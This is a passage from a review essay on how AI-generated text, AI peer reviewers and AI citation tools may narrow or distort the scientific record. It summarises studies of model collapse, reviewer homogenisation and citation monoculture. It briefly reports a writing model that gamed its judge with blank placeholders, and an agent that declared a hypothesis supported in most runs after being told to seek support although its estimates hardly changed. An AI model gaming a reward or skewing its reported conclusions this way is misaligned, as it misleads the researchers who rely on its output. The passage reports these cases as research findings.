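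The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied large-scale training with a single round of synthetic data. Mixing natural text with text that a model had rephrased from existing documents often improved the new model. Mixing in textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch often made the new model worse, even when most of the mixture was natural text. A plausible reason is that rephrased text takes its content from a source, while a textbook written from scratch contains only what the model had already learned.

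Variable selection can also make collapse worse. In genetics and other fields with many variables, researchers often rank the variables by how closely each is related to the outcome, and keep only the highest-ranked ones before fitting a model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested this step on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity, replacing the real outcomes with ones generated by successive models. The selected genes increasingly differed from those selected using real outcomes. Fitting the final model to real outcomes couldn't fully correct this, because the discarded genes were no longer available to it.

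Keeping some real outcomes in every round reduced the problem. Accumulating data avoided it only under certain conditions, because more data can't correct a ranking that is already wrong. Zhang and Chen also cite work by Qiao and colleagues (2026) in which biased selection of examples, as opposed to variables, sped up collapse.

### What this means for the scientific record

None of these studies tested models on successive generations of scientific papers, so what follows is inference. Because old papers remain available, the scientific record resembles accumulation much more than replacement, so complete collapse is very unlikely.

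Old papers can't help with new findings, however. A model can learn about a disease discovered this year only from papers written this year, so for that topic what matters is how much of the data in those papers is real. Data is real in this sense if it comes from observing the world, regardless of who wrote the text. A paper that reports an actual experiment adds new evidence even if a model polished the prose, but a review that a model wrote from earlier reviews adds none, even if a person edited every sentence. A field's literature could therefore grow while its share of real information shrinks, and models trained on it would learn about new topics more slowly.

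Peer review's selection of papers is also far from random. Wang, Niu and Li proved that if the real data are biased and nobody corrects the bias, the models converge to the biased picture. In science, that would be the picture in published papers, which can differ from the truth if journals prefer some results to others. AI reviewers could add their own biases, such as the lower scores that Li and colleagues found for papers about the failures of AI. These biases could grow if AI reviewers train on AI-written reviews.

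Even mild selection can remove most surprising findings over time. Suppose that 5 percent of correct findings are surprising, and that reviewers accept 90 percent of the ordinary ones and 60 percent of the surprising ones. If each generation of models learned only from accepted papers and wrote the next batch in the same proportions, the surprising share would fall to 3.4 percent after one round and 0.7 percent after five. Old papers and new experiments would slow this decline, but models are still likely to lose correct results first when few papers mention them. Even before language models existed, few papers mentioned the ones that contradicted the beta-amyloid theory of muscle disease.

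No one has shown that a deployed model has degraded because it trained on AI-written text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* notes a large gap between forecasts of collapse and the progress developers have made with synthetic data. Schaeffer and colleagues expect overall performance to hold up in realistic conditions but rare data to be lost, though they can't say how much or how quickly.

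Better overall performance doesn't rule out the loss of rare findings, because benchmarks mostly test widely known ones. It would also be hard to connect such a loss to AI-written text. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse describe how it unfolds but give no procedure for judging a dataset whose origins nobody has labelled. One test would be to ask successive models about correct findings from before 2022 that only one or two papers report, and about well-known findings of the same age. If newer models did better on the well-known findings but worse on the obscure ones, that would be an early warning that rare findings were being lost. To show that AI-written text was the cause, developers would have to train two models that differed only in how much of it their training data contained.

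## Whether AI reviewers trained on AI reviews judge more alike

When models train on model output, rare cases tend to disappear first. In peer review, the rare case may be the reviewer who gives a low score to a paper the other reviewers like. If AI reviewers learn from AI-written reviews, such judgments could become rarer with each generation of models, and a paper's three reviewers might all give essentially the same opinion.

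### How reviews become training data

Developers can train a reviewing model on OpenReview's public reviews, with each paper as the input and its review as the target output. If they use the ICLR 2026 reviews, their training data will include the 21 percent that Pangram's detector classed as fully AI-generated, unless they filter those out.

Fine-tuning on reviews mainly teaches a model their style and structure, according to the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026). Some developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and learns to produce more like those that receive a high score, called the reward. The developers of the REMOR system, for instance, reward reviews for criticism, relevance and suggestions that authors can act on.

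A reviewer model can also supply the reward for training another model to write papers or propose ideas. The second model then learns to produce whatever the reviewer scores highly, including work with flaws the reviewer misses.

### CycleResearcher and its reviewer

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built one model to write papers and another to review them. They fine-tuned the reviewer model, CycleReviewer, on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. For each paper, it writes several reviews, from the harshest to the most favourable, and then a senior reviewer's recommendation. The paper's score is the average of the simulated reviewers' scores.

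The writing model, CycleResearcher, first learned from about 12,700 papers that leading conferences had accepted. Training then continued in rounds:

1. CycleResearcher takes the reference list of a recent paper, with abstracts of the cited works, and writes three new papers.
2. CycleReviewer scores all three.
3. The highest-scoring paper becomes the good example and the lowest-scoring one the bad example.
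4. Training makes CycleResearcher more likely to write papers like the good example and less likely to write papers like the bad one.
5. The updated model writes the papers for the next round.

To save time, Weng and colleagues had CycleResearcher invent its experimental results. The reward therefore couldn't depend on whether a method worked.

CycleReviewer also graded the finished papers. Those from the smallest version of CycleResearcher averaged 5.36, compared with 5.24 for human-written preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers. Without the reward training, the average was 5.12. When CycleReviewer picked the best of 100 generated papers, the average rose to 7.02. Three human experts gave papers selected this way an average of 4.8, below the 5.5 that reviewers gave the average ICLR 2024 submission. Choosing the best of 100 papers by one reviewer's scores tends to favor papers that reviewer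 overrates.

Weng and colleagues also report that CycleReviewer predicted the average score of a paper's other reviewers better than an individual human did, with a typical error of 0.92 points compared with 1.16. But CycleReviewer's score is itself an average of several simulated opinions, which gives it an advantage over one person's score. The measure also counts it as an error when a person scores a paper lower because they noticed a flaw that the others missed.

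### Other learned evaluators

SPARK, described in *Spark* (Sanyal, Moon and colleagues, 2025), uses its evaluator, Judge, as a filter and not as a reward. Sanyal and colleagues trained Judge on 600,000 reviews from OpenReview. To keep results from influencing how it assesses ideas, they had a language model rewrite abstracts and reviews to leave the results out, so some of Judge's training data was AI-written. Judge writes several critiques of each new idea, and another language model uses them to accept or reject it. SPARK has produced and filtered more than 10,000 ideas. Sanyal and colleagues tested Judge against later human reviews, but report no expert grading of SPARK's ideas.

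In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on reviews and then rewarded it for scores that matched papers' later citation counts, with 50 citations equivalent to a 10. They tested it on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. Its scores correlated with citations at 0.61, but citations were both the training target and the test, a circularity they acknowledge. In a blinded study of 40 submissions, the reviews were no more factually accurate after the citation training (3.84) than before it (3.92). Rasool and colleagues also warn that if editors used the scores to choose papers, a low prediction could fulfil itself by reducing a paper's visibility and so its citations.

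In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) also used citations. They rewarded a model called Scientific Judge for picking the more-cited paper in each of 720,341 pairs from the same field and period. Another model, Scientific Thinker, then proposed several follow-up ideas to a given paper. Scientific Judge compared each idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

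Three other language models compared the larger Scientific Thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training, and by majority vote they rated the trained model's ideas better 81.5 percent of the time. The figure was still 73.0 percent when a language model without the citation training supplied the reward, so much of the improvement may come from learning what language models in general rate highly. Nobody tested whether the ideas worked.

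Human experts often disagree with these evaluators. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two experts choose the better idea in 50 pairs, each with one human-written and one AI-written idea. Scientific Judge agreed with the experts only 20 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected by chance. In a separate test on conference submissions, CycleReviewer picked the idea from the accepted paper 51.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Both tests used short summaries of ideas, whereas CycleReviewer was trained on full papers and Scientific Judge on titles and abstracts, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered their scores. Xin and colleagues were also presenting their own competing evaluator.

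A writing model can even learn to get a high reward without proposing an idea. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a model that began to submit blank placeholders. The judge, which had the real paper's abstract for comparison, filled in the missing idea itself and gave full marks.

### An experiment with AI-written reviews

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, tested what happens when AI reviewers learn from AI-written reviews. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, most of which predate the widespread use of ChatGPT in reviewing. This first AI reviewer then reviewed ICLR 2024 papers.

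Ho and colleagues trained four successors from that first reviewer on 2024 reviews. The first reviewer had written 0, 33, 66 or 100 percent of the reviews, depending on the successor, and the rest were the conference's official reviews. All four successors were trained on the same number of reviews with the same settings. Each then reviewed the same 2,000 papers three times. None of these papers had appeared in training.

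| Measure | 0% AI-written | 33% AI-written | 100% AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 3 | 20.1% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Ratings of 6 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Entropy of ratings | 2.31 | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Distance between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.142 |
| Spread of reviews across papers | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.579 |

Entropy measures how evenly a reviewer uses the rating scale, and is zero if every paper gets the same rating. Using five ratings equally often gives an entropy of about 2.3, and using four gives 2. The official reviews had an entropy of 2.38, so even the successor trained only on official reviews gave slightly less varied ratings than the people it imitated.

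The last two measures convert each review's text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, as Baumann and colleagues did. A small semantic distance between two lists means that the reviews are similar in wording and meaning. When the AI-written share of the training data rose from 0 to 100 percent, the distance between reviews of the same paper fell by about 11 percent, and the spread across different papers fell by about 5 percent.

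The main change was that the AI reviewers gave fewer low ratings. When an official reviewer had given a paper a 3, the share of AI ratings that were also 3 fell from 36.0 to 21.8 percent, while the share that were 5 or 6 rose from 54.7 to 68.5 percent. A conference that relied on these ratings would find it harder to separate weak papers from borderline ones.

Overall agreement with the official recommendations fell much less, from 74.55 to 72.53 percent. This test is lenient because the AI reviewer's rating counts as an exact match if it equals any one of the paper's official ratings. The average distance from a paper's mean official rating rose from 1.146 to 1.152 points, a change smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

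### A second generation and a partial repair

Ho and colleagues then trained another generation from two of the successors, one trained on no AI-written reviews and one trained on data containing 33 percent. Each of the two wrote the AI reviews used to train its own successors. When the new training data contained 33, 66 or 100 percent AI-written reviews, models descended from the 33 percent successor wrote reviews of the same paper that were 3.0, 5.1 and 7.9 percent closer together, respectively, than those of their counterparts. When the new data contained only official reviews, the two groups' reviews were almost equally varied. A round of training on official reviews therefore seems to restore most of the lost variety, at least after a single earlier round with 33 percent AI-written reviews.

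They also tried activation steering, a fix that needs no retraining. For 500 papers, they compared the model's internal activity when it processed an official review with its activity when it processed its own review of the same paper. They averaged the differences and added a quarter of that average to the model's final layer while it wrote new reviews. This pushed the model towards the official reviews' style of judgment.

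For the successor trained entirely on AI-written reviews, steering recovered almost half of the lost exact agreement, raising it to 73.42 percent, but only about an eighth of the lost entropy. Reviews of the same paper became even more alike, with the distance between them falling from 0.142 to 0.132, perhaps because steering pushes every review in the same direction. Ho and colleagues saw the same mixed effects in TrustReviewer, a reviewer model they trained on 112,743 official reviews. Steering raised its exact agreement from 73.85 to 75.40 percent but made its reviews of the same paper slightly more alike.

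### How much the experiment shows

The experiment is good evidence that training on AI-written reviews can make a later AI reviewer less varied, because the four successors differed only in their training reviews. It is weaker evidence about how much this will happen in practice, because Ho and colleagues tested only one small model, one conference and at most two rounds of training on AI-written reviews.

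Most of the change in ratings had already appeared when 33 percent of the reviews were AI-written. Entropy was slightly lower at 33 percent than at 100 percent, so the ratings did not steadily get worse as the share of AI-written reviews rose. If this holds elsewhere, developers can't assume that a minority of AI-written reviews is harmless. But the experiment included no share between 0 and 33 percent, the range that contains Pangram's estimate for ICLR 2026. AI reviews at a real conference also come from many models and users, which may preserve more variety than one model's output. And each AI-written review in the experiment replaced an official one, whereas a real archive keeps its older human reviews.

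Some of the official 2024 reviews may already contain AI-written text. If so, the 0 percent group is not entirely human-written, and the experiment probably underestimates the effect.

The text measures also mix style with substance. But when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions in each review, the difference in similarity between AI and human reviews became clearer, so style is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nobody has checked whether the criticisms that disappeared in Ho and colleagues' experiment were valid.

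One round of training on AI-written reviews also affects how varied a model's reviews are less than the choice of model does. Before any fine-tuning on reviews, Llama had a rating entropy of 1.53, and the distance between its reviews of the same paper was 0.075. The successor trained entirely on AI-written reviews scored higher on both measures, at 2.18 and 0.142. A conference that replaced a general chatbot with a specialised reviewer model might therefore get more varied reviews, even if AI wrote some of that model's training data.

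### When disagreement is useful

Reviews can become less varied without becoming less accurate. Suppose one reviewer gives a paper an 8, and another gives it a 3 after misreading a table. If an AI reviewer always gives the paper a 6, that disagreement disappears, but nothing useful is lost because the disagreement came from a mistake.

Other disagreements arise because reviewers know different things. Goyal, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing*, studied nearly 5,000 submissions to ICML 2020 and adjusted for factors such as the reviewers' expertise. Groups of reviewers covered more in their reviews and repeated one another less if they worked on different topics, had different levels of seniority or belonged to different circles of co-authors. Reviewers from different organisations also repeated one another less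 but did not cover more, and geographical diversity had no clear benefit on either measure. Three runs of one AI reviewer have none of these differences in background.

The value of a second opinion also depends on how the area chair uses it. Suppose a paper has a fatal flaw, and each of three reviewers has a 30 percent chance of spotting it. If they notice things independently, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one spots it. If they always notice the same things, that chance falls to 30 percent, although each reviewer is just as accurate.

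That advantage disappears if the chair just counts votes, because at least two of the three independent reviewers spot the flaw only 22 percent of the time. A lone reviewer who spots it helps only if the chair reads the objection and checks it. Checking is easiest for a specific claim, such as a mistake in a proof, and hardest for a judgment about whether a strange idea is worth pursuing.

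## Whether AI narrows what scientists cite and study

Reviewers who judge alike could narrow what journals publish. Scientists also use AI before review, to find references and plan studies, and this could narrow what they cite and study even if every reference is real and every result correct. Researchers have looked for this narrowing in experiments on citation choice and in large counts of published topics. So far, the experiments show more of it than the counts do.

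### Eleven models and the same favourite papers

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models choose the same papers when nothing on the page reveals which ones are famous. The study used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique in which a small AI model learns to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, so none was obscure or a classic. The models saw each paper's real title and abstract with invented authors and a random year, but no venue or citation count.

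In each of 120 prompts, a model was given 30 of these papers, drawn at random, and asked to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten. The limit was needed because in trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no clear preference. For comparison, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated the results of picking the same number of papers at random from the same 30.

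Each of the eleven models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, cited some papers disproportionately often. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23.3 to 30.2 percent of the citations, compared with 15.6 percent under random choice. Depending on the model, 2 to 20 papers received no citations, although each appeared in about 30 prompts. Under random choice, a given paper would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of receiving none.

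The models also had largely the same favourites, which makes this a citation monoculture. A single pattern explained 68 to 73 percent of the variation across the models' preferences, depending on how the calculation treated noise. Preferences correlated at 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company and at 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies. When all eleven models saw the same 30 papers, they left an average of five or six uncited by any model. If each model had independently picked a third of the papers, only about one paper in every three sets would have gone uncited.

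The models tended to favour papers on core methods over applied ones. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was among the favourites, while a paper on detecting objects in 3D was among those they avoided. They were responding to the content of the abstracts. GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed when the papers were reworded. When Alemohammad and colleagues attached the titles and abstracts to different invented authors and years, the preferences stayed with the text, although the random surnames still accounted for about 5 percent of the variation. It is unclear whether the models learned in training which kinds of papers scientists cite, or simply agree on what a citable abstract looks like.

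Eight experts in the field did the same task for 53 of the prompts, and their citations showed no comparable concentration. The most-cited tenth of papers received 18.9 percent of the experts' citations, almost exactly the 18.7 percent expected by chance with this smaller set. For the models, that share ranged from 24.5 to 31.9 percent on the same prompts. The experts only had to select papers, whereas the models had to write a text, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the models' citations were about as concentrated when they only selected papers.

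These results don't show that the experts chose better. One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, and the pooled choices looked random on nearly every measure. That pattern could have come from either a thoughtful reader who found different merits in each set of papers or someone who clicked on ten papers without much thought.

The experiment also covered only one topic and used only two versions of the prompt. Asking a model for the same kind of review 60 times is likely to produce similar references, but a scientist who needs support for a particular claim has more reason to look beyond the usual papers.

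### Why mixing models helps so little

An obvious remedy is to use models from several companies. But mixing cancels out only the preferences on which the models differ. Suppose that a share s of a typical model's excess concentration comes from a preference that all models have in common, and that the rest is peculiar to each model. A mixture of L models then keeps roughly

s + (1 − s)/L

of the excess. With s = 0.7 and eleven models, 73 percent remains. With an unlimited number of models, 70 percent would still remain.

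This is close to what Alemohammad and colleagues measured. Two reference lists written by the same model had about 1.3 papers in common, compared with 0.8 by chance. An equal mixture of all eleven models removed 28 percent of that excess, which would lower the overlap to about 1.2 papers.

They then searched for the best mixture of models, which still left 55 percent of the excess. It worked mainly by dropping the eight models with the strongest preferences and keeping the other three. The best single model left 60 percent, so a tool's developers would gain more from choosing that model than from adding others to it.

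### When AI-written papers join the pool

Alemohammad and colleagues also repeated the task over twelve rounds, adding 120 AI-written papers to the pool after each round. They used eight models from OpenAI and Google and excluded the Claude models because those kept exceeding the ten-citation limit. By the last round the pool held 1,440 papers, and random sets of 30 contained an average of 2.4 of the original human-written papers.

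The models cited a growing share of the human-written papers they saw, from 33 percent in the first round to an average of 63 percent in the last. They cited AI-written papers at about the rate expected by chance. Even so, the human-written papers' share of all citations fell from 100 to 15.6 percent, because so few were left to cite. (It is a coincidence that this equals the figure for random choice above.)

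This rise could have happened without the models' preference for human-written papers growing stronger, because a favoured paper is more likely to be cited when the set contains fewer other favoured papers. Within single rounds, each additional human-written paper lowered the others' chance of being cited by up to 3 percentage points, depending on the model. This effect can't explain the whole rise, since AI-written papers from later rounds also attracted fewer citations than those from earlier rounds. The experiment can't show whether the models favoured human-written papers because they were better or for some other reason.

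Each model also cited some AI-written papers more than others, but the models agreed much less on which ones. The models' citation rates correlated at 0.20 for AI-written papers, compared with 0.68 for human-written ones. The monoculture was therefore mostly in citations of the existing literature.

In these rounds, a citation never made a paper easier to find, but it can in real search tools. OpenScholar gives weight to citation counts, so papers that models cite often could rise in its rankings and collect more citations.

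### Famous papers and gentler criticism

Alemohammad and colleagues hid every sign of fame. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, studied what models cite when they have to come up with the papers themselves. They took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences and hid the nearly 64,000 citation sentences one at a time. Six models each wrote a replacement for every hidden sentence and named as many real papers as the original had cited. Each model received the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year.

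For the same type of citation, the papers the models named had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the authors had chosen, and they tended to be older. But the models also cited people further from the authors' circle of collaborators, so they may spread credit beyond that circle while concentrating it on highly cited papers.

The preference for famous papers may look stronger than it is. The comparison includes only references that Liu, Chen and colleagues could match to a database, which they managed for 87 percent of the authors' references but only 40 to 82 percent of the models'. Models probably find it easier to recall a famous paper's details correctly, so more of their obscure choices may have dropped out. (Invented references also mostly credit prominent researchers.)

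The models were also less critical than the authors. Another language model classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it, or only mentioning it. Contrasting sentences made up 19 percent of the authors' sentences and 11 to 17 percent of the models'. The models turned 13 to 31 percent of the authors' contrasting citations into supporting ones, but only 4 to 8 percent of supporting citations into contrasting ones.

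A decline in criticism would make errors harder to correct. The beta-amyloid theory of muscle disease looked settled partly because authors rarely cited the papers that contradicted it. In the conference papers, the work that authors cited for contrast was newer and less famous than the work they cited for support, with an average of 322 citations compared with 583. If authors criticised less, newer and less famous work might get less attention.

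However, this experiment doesn't show that published papers have become less critical. A model given only the sentences around a gap has no information about what the authors' own experiments contradicted. Scientists who ask a model to polish a paragraph supply the criticism themselves, but they should check that the model hasn't removed it.

Author names can also influence what a model cites. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested four older models on lists of references, varying only the gender of the authors' invented names. GPT-4o chose the same work more often under male names when the list had unequal numbers of male and female names, while the other three models showed no consistent gender preference. None of the four showed a significant bias when the numbers were equal.

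### What 41 million papers show

The best-known evidence on research topics comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics because researchers in those fields develop AI methods themselves.

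A classifier picked out 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent, that appeared to use AI, based on their titles and abstracts. The methods ranged from older statistical ones, such as principal component analysis, to neural networks and language models. A paper written with ChatGPT's help wouldn't count unless its title or abstract showed a use of AI.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They also led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Much of this gap probably reflects which scientists adopt AI. Hao and colleagues compared scientists who began using AI in their third year with others whose early careers had gone about equally well. By the tenth year, the AI users were ahead by only 10 percent in papers and 24 percent in citations.

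To measure how much ground a set of papers covers, they converted each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, much as Baumann and colleagues did, and treated the list as the paper's position in space. They drew 1,000 papers at random, calculated the average position c, and measured the distance from there to the furthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the position of paper i. They repeated this 1,000 times in each field, for AI papers and for other papers. The typical knowledge extent of AI papers was 4.63 percent smaller, and AI papers covered less ground in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. A measure that depends on one distant paper can be erratic, but a measure of how evenly the papers spread out gave the same picture.

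Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds", because many scientists gather around one popular result without building on each other's work. They suspect that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data. AI use was more common in topics whose papers often mention data, and this correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. Messeri and Crockett had similarly warned that questions suited to AI would crowd out the rest.

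The 4.63 percent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't measure how much science has shrunk since AI arrived. Adding narrow papers to a field reduces what the field covers only if scientists give up other topics to write them, and 0.75 percent of papers can't have displaced much.

Papers that share any method also tend to resemble one another. The classifier identified AI papers by the wording of their titles and abstracts, and knowledge extent is calculated from the same text. Terms such as "neural network" could therefore make AI papers appear more similar even if their subjects were as varied as those of other papers. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

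### Topics before and after ChatGPT

Bekkerman and colleagues compared science before and after ChatGPT, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year and discipline, they drew random pairs of papers and measured how much their use of technical terms differed, from 0 (identical use) to 1 (no terms in common). A lower average over time would mean that papers were becoming more alike.

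The average barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell by 0.016 over the decade, but this decline began well before 2022, as researchers concentrated on deep learning, and it has slowed slightly since.

Papers in the health and life sciences grew more alike at a faster rate after 2022, but much of the similarity came from standard statements about licences, data availability and conflicts of interest, so it may not be an effect of AI. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of the increase in similarity disappeared.

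After the correction, a little evidence of a faster decline after 2022 remained in the health sciences, where the figures favoured it by about seven to one. That evidence vanished when 2025 was left out. Three years of data after 2022 were enough to limit the size of any effect, but not to rule one out.

Their measure would also barely change if many papers moved to one new topic. Two random papers have so little in common that the average distance is about 0.98. If a tenth of a discipline's papers moved to the same topic, only one random pair in 100 would contain two of them. If any two papers on that topic were 0.90 apart, the average would fall by 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008, which is a twentieth of the decline in computer science.

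The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Hao and colleagues | Bekkerman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1980–2025 | 2015–2025 |
| Disciplines | Six natural sciences | Computer science, mathematics, physics, health and life sciences |
| Text | Titles and abstracts | Full papers |
| Meaning of AI | AI methods of any kind used in the research | Language models, from late 2022 |
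| Comparison | AI papers with other papers | Papers after 2022 with the earlier trend |
| Result | AI papers cover less ground | Little sign of a break caused by language models |

Both results can therefore be true, since papers that use AI can cover a narrow range while the range of the whole literature hardly changes. The narrowing would show up in the whole literature only if these papers became a large part of it. Computer science comes closest to that, and its papers have become more alike, but much of its research is also about AI, so the similarity may come from the subject rather than the tool.

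AI can also draw scientists towards neglected topics. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins, including many never determined by experiment. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that after AlphaFold, basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to proteins that already had one. It found no similar shift in early drug development so far. This fits the idea that scientists choose topics that have data, because AlphaFold supplied data on proteins that had lacked it.

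*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, though the results depend on how researchers used it. The range of topics could still narrow, because many papers can each combine ideas in a new way while addressing the same popular question.

### Do AI agents analyse data alike?

Research could also narrow if scientists kept asking varied questions but let AI answer them all in the same way. In one experiment, 73 teams of researchers used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, later gave the same task to two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. The agents planned the analysis, wrote the code and drew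 a conclusion without human help.

The agents didn't settle on a single method. Codex tried an average of 18 statistical models per run and Claude Code tried 53, compared with 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' models exactly matched a human one, but most estimates from Codex, Claude Code and the human teams showed no clear effect of immigration.

The agents' choices showed some signs of uniformity. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 percent of its runs and hardly ever tried the main alternative, which Claude Code used in 70 percent of its runs. When the task involved combining several survey questions into one scale, both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction. They seem to have built the scale from a more uniform set of questions than the human teams.

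When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent. If many scientists gave their agents instructions like this, a field could use many different methods and still keep publishing the same conclusion.

The experiment covers one widely discussed task in one field. The agents could search the web, so they may have found what earlier researchers had done with the data. They also didn't choose the question themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI agents would choose the same questions to study.

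### When shared tools help and when they harm

The simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues helps to explain why a shared tool can hold research back. In their model, the success of a team's strategy is the average of what each of its N yes-or-no decisions contributes:

success = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_N)/N.

The contribution of each decision also depends on K of the others. A team can improve its decisions one by one if K is zero, but can easily get stuck if K is large.

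Suppose a laboratory can use an old or a new animal model and an old or a new dose of a drug. Its success is 0.6 if both are old, 0.4 if only the animal model is new, 0.5 if only the dose is new, and 1 if both are new. A laboratory that starts with both old and changes one thing at a time will never reach the best combination, because either change alone makes its results worse. It needs to learn from a laboratory that started with a different combination.

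If a tool gives every laboratory the same advice, there may soon be none left trying a different approach. For this reason, uniform advice usually did harm in the simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, except when used moderately on problems whose parts were fairly independent. They also tested a tool that picked at random from several good strategies instead of always recommending the best one. Unlike tailored advice, it helped reliably only with that kind of problem.

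Unlike real teams, the simulated teams know exactly how successful each strategy is and adopt a change only if it improves their results. Their tool is also competent in the decisions it covers and never makes up facts. Narrowing can therefore do harm even if the advice is accurate. But the conditions that make narrowing harmful can be changed. Common standards and protocols can make one part of a project less dependent on the rest, which would make a shared tool safer to use.

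*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) models a different trade-off. In that model, using more AI produces more studies, but it also makes their errors more alike and hides more of the results that show no effect. The standard formula for an average shows why similar errors matter. If n studies each have an error variance of σ² and any two of their errors correlate at r, the variance of their average is

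σ²[r + (1 − r)/n].

The arithmetic is the same as for mixing models. With r = 0.1, a million studies are hardly better than ten independent ones. A mixture of human and AI research therefore does best in the model. The ideal share of AI is lower in mature fields, which already have many studies and gain less from more.

### Telling an AI effect from a fashion

Scientists crowded into popular topics long before they had AI. Hao and colleagues compared citations of AI papers with those of papers on nanotechnology, an earlier fashion, and found that nanotechnology's citation advantage eventually faded while AI's lasted. It would also be useful to compare the range of topics the two sets of papers covered. If nanotechnology papers also covered a range about 5 percent narrower than other papers, the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found would have little to do with AI in particular.

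Better records of how scientists use AI would help too. The large studies rely on the wording of abstracts or the date of publication, and neither shows whether a chatbot suggested the research question or only corrected the grammar. If journals asked authors which stages of a project involved AI, researchers could follow people before and after they began using it to choose topics, and compare them with colleagues in the same field who didn't. An effect of AI should appear mainly among the users, whereas a topic that was simply in fashion would attract both groups. These studies would also need to record which topics the users left, because a topic's share of a growing field can shrink even if no researchers leave it.

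People who adopt AI differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing the two groups is less informative than studying events that affect some topics and not others. Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold compares proteins that gained their first structures from it with proteins that didn't. Fashions in biology could affect both groups, so they are less likely to explain a difference between them. A literature tool could allow a similar comparison by adding one publisher's older papers to its index a year before another's.

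The most direct test for citations would be a randomised trial. A literature tool could rank papers as usual for half of its users and show the other half more of the papers that models tend to overlook. Alemohammad and colleagues say this remedy is untested. The tool's operators would need to record the lists each user saw and, with permission, link them to the papers that user later published. If the second group cited a wider range of work, research fashions couldn't explain the difference, because both groups would have been exposed to the same ones.

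## Whether outside checks can correct errors that AI authors and reviewers share

If many studies contain the same error and AI reviewers all miss it, averaging the studies or adding more such reviewers helps little. An outside check, such as an experiment, a replication or a computer-checked proof, gives a result that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. These checks are needed more the more often different models make the same mistakes.

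### How an error locks in

The imaginary paper from the first section claimed that a training trick halves the error rate on small datasets. Suppose the AI author got this result by accidentally testing the trick on examples that were also in the training data. An AI reviewer with the same blind spot misses the overlap and recommends acceptance. A literature tool retrieves the paper for a second AI author, which tries the trick, makes the same mistake and gets the same result. The next AI reviewer searches the literature and finds two papers in agreement. The author, the reviewer and the literature tool seem to confirm one another, but they agree because of the same blind spot.

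A mistake that AI authors and reviewers share lasts longer than an ordinary one, because someone who doesn't share an ordinary mistake eventually reads the paper. A shared mistake remains until outside evidence contradicts it, such as a test of the paper's method on new data.

We can calculate how much a second reviewer's agreement is worth. Let each of two reviewers accept 90 percent of sound claims and 10 percent of false ones. If their errors are independent, both accept a sound claim 81 percent of the time and a false one 1 percent of the time, a ratio of 81 to 1. If they always make the same mistakes, the ratio is 9 to 1, the same as for one reviewer. In between, two reviewers who each accept a share p of false claims, and whose errors correlate at ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

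p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, that is 6.4 percent. For sound claims, the same correlation gives 86.4 percent, so the ratio is only 13.5 to 1.

### How often models make the same mistake

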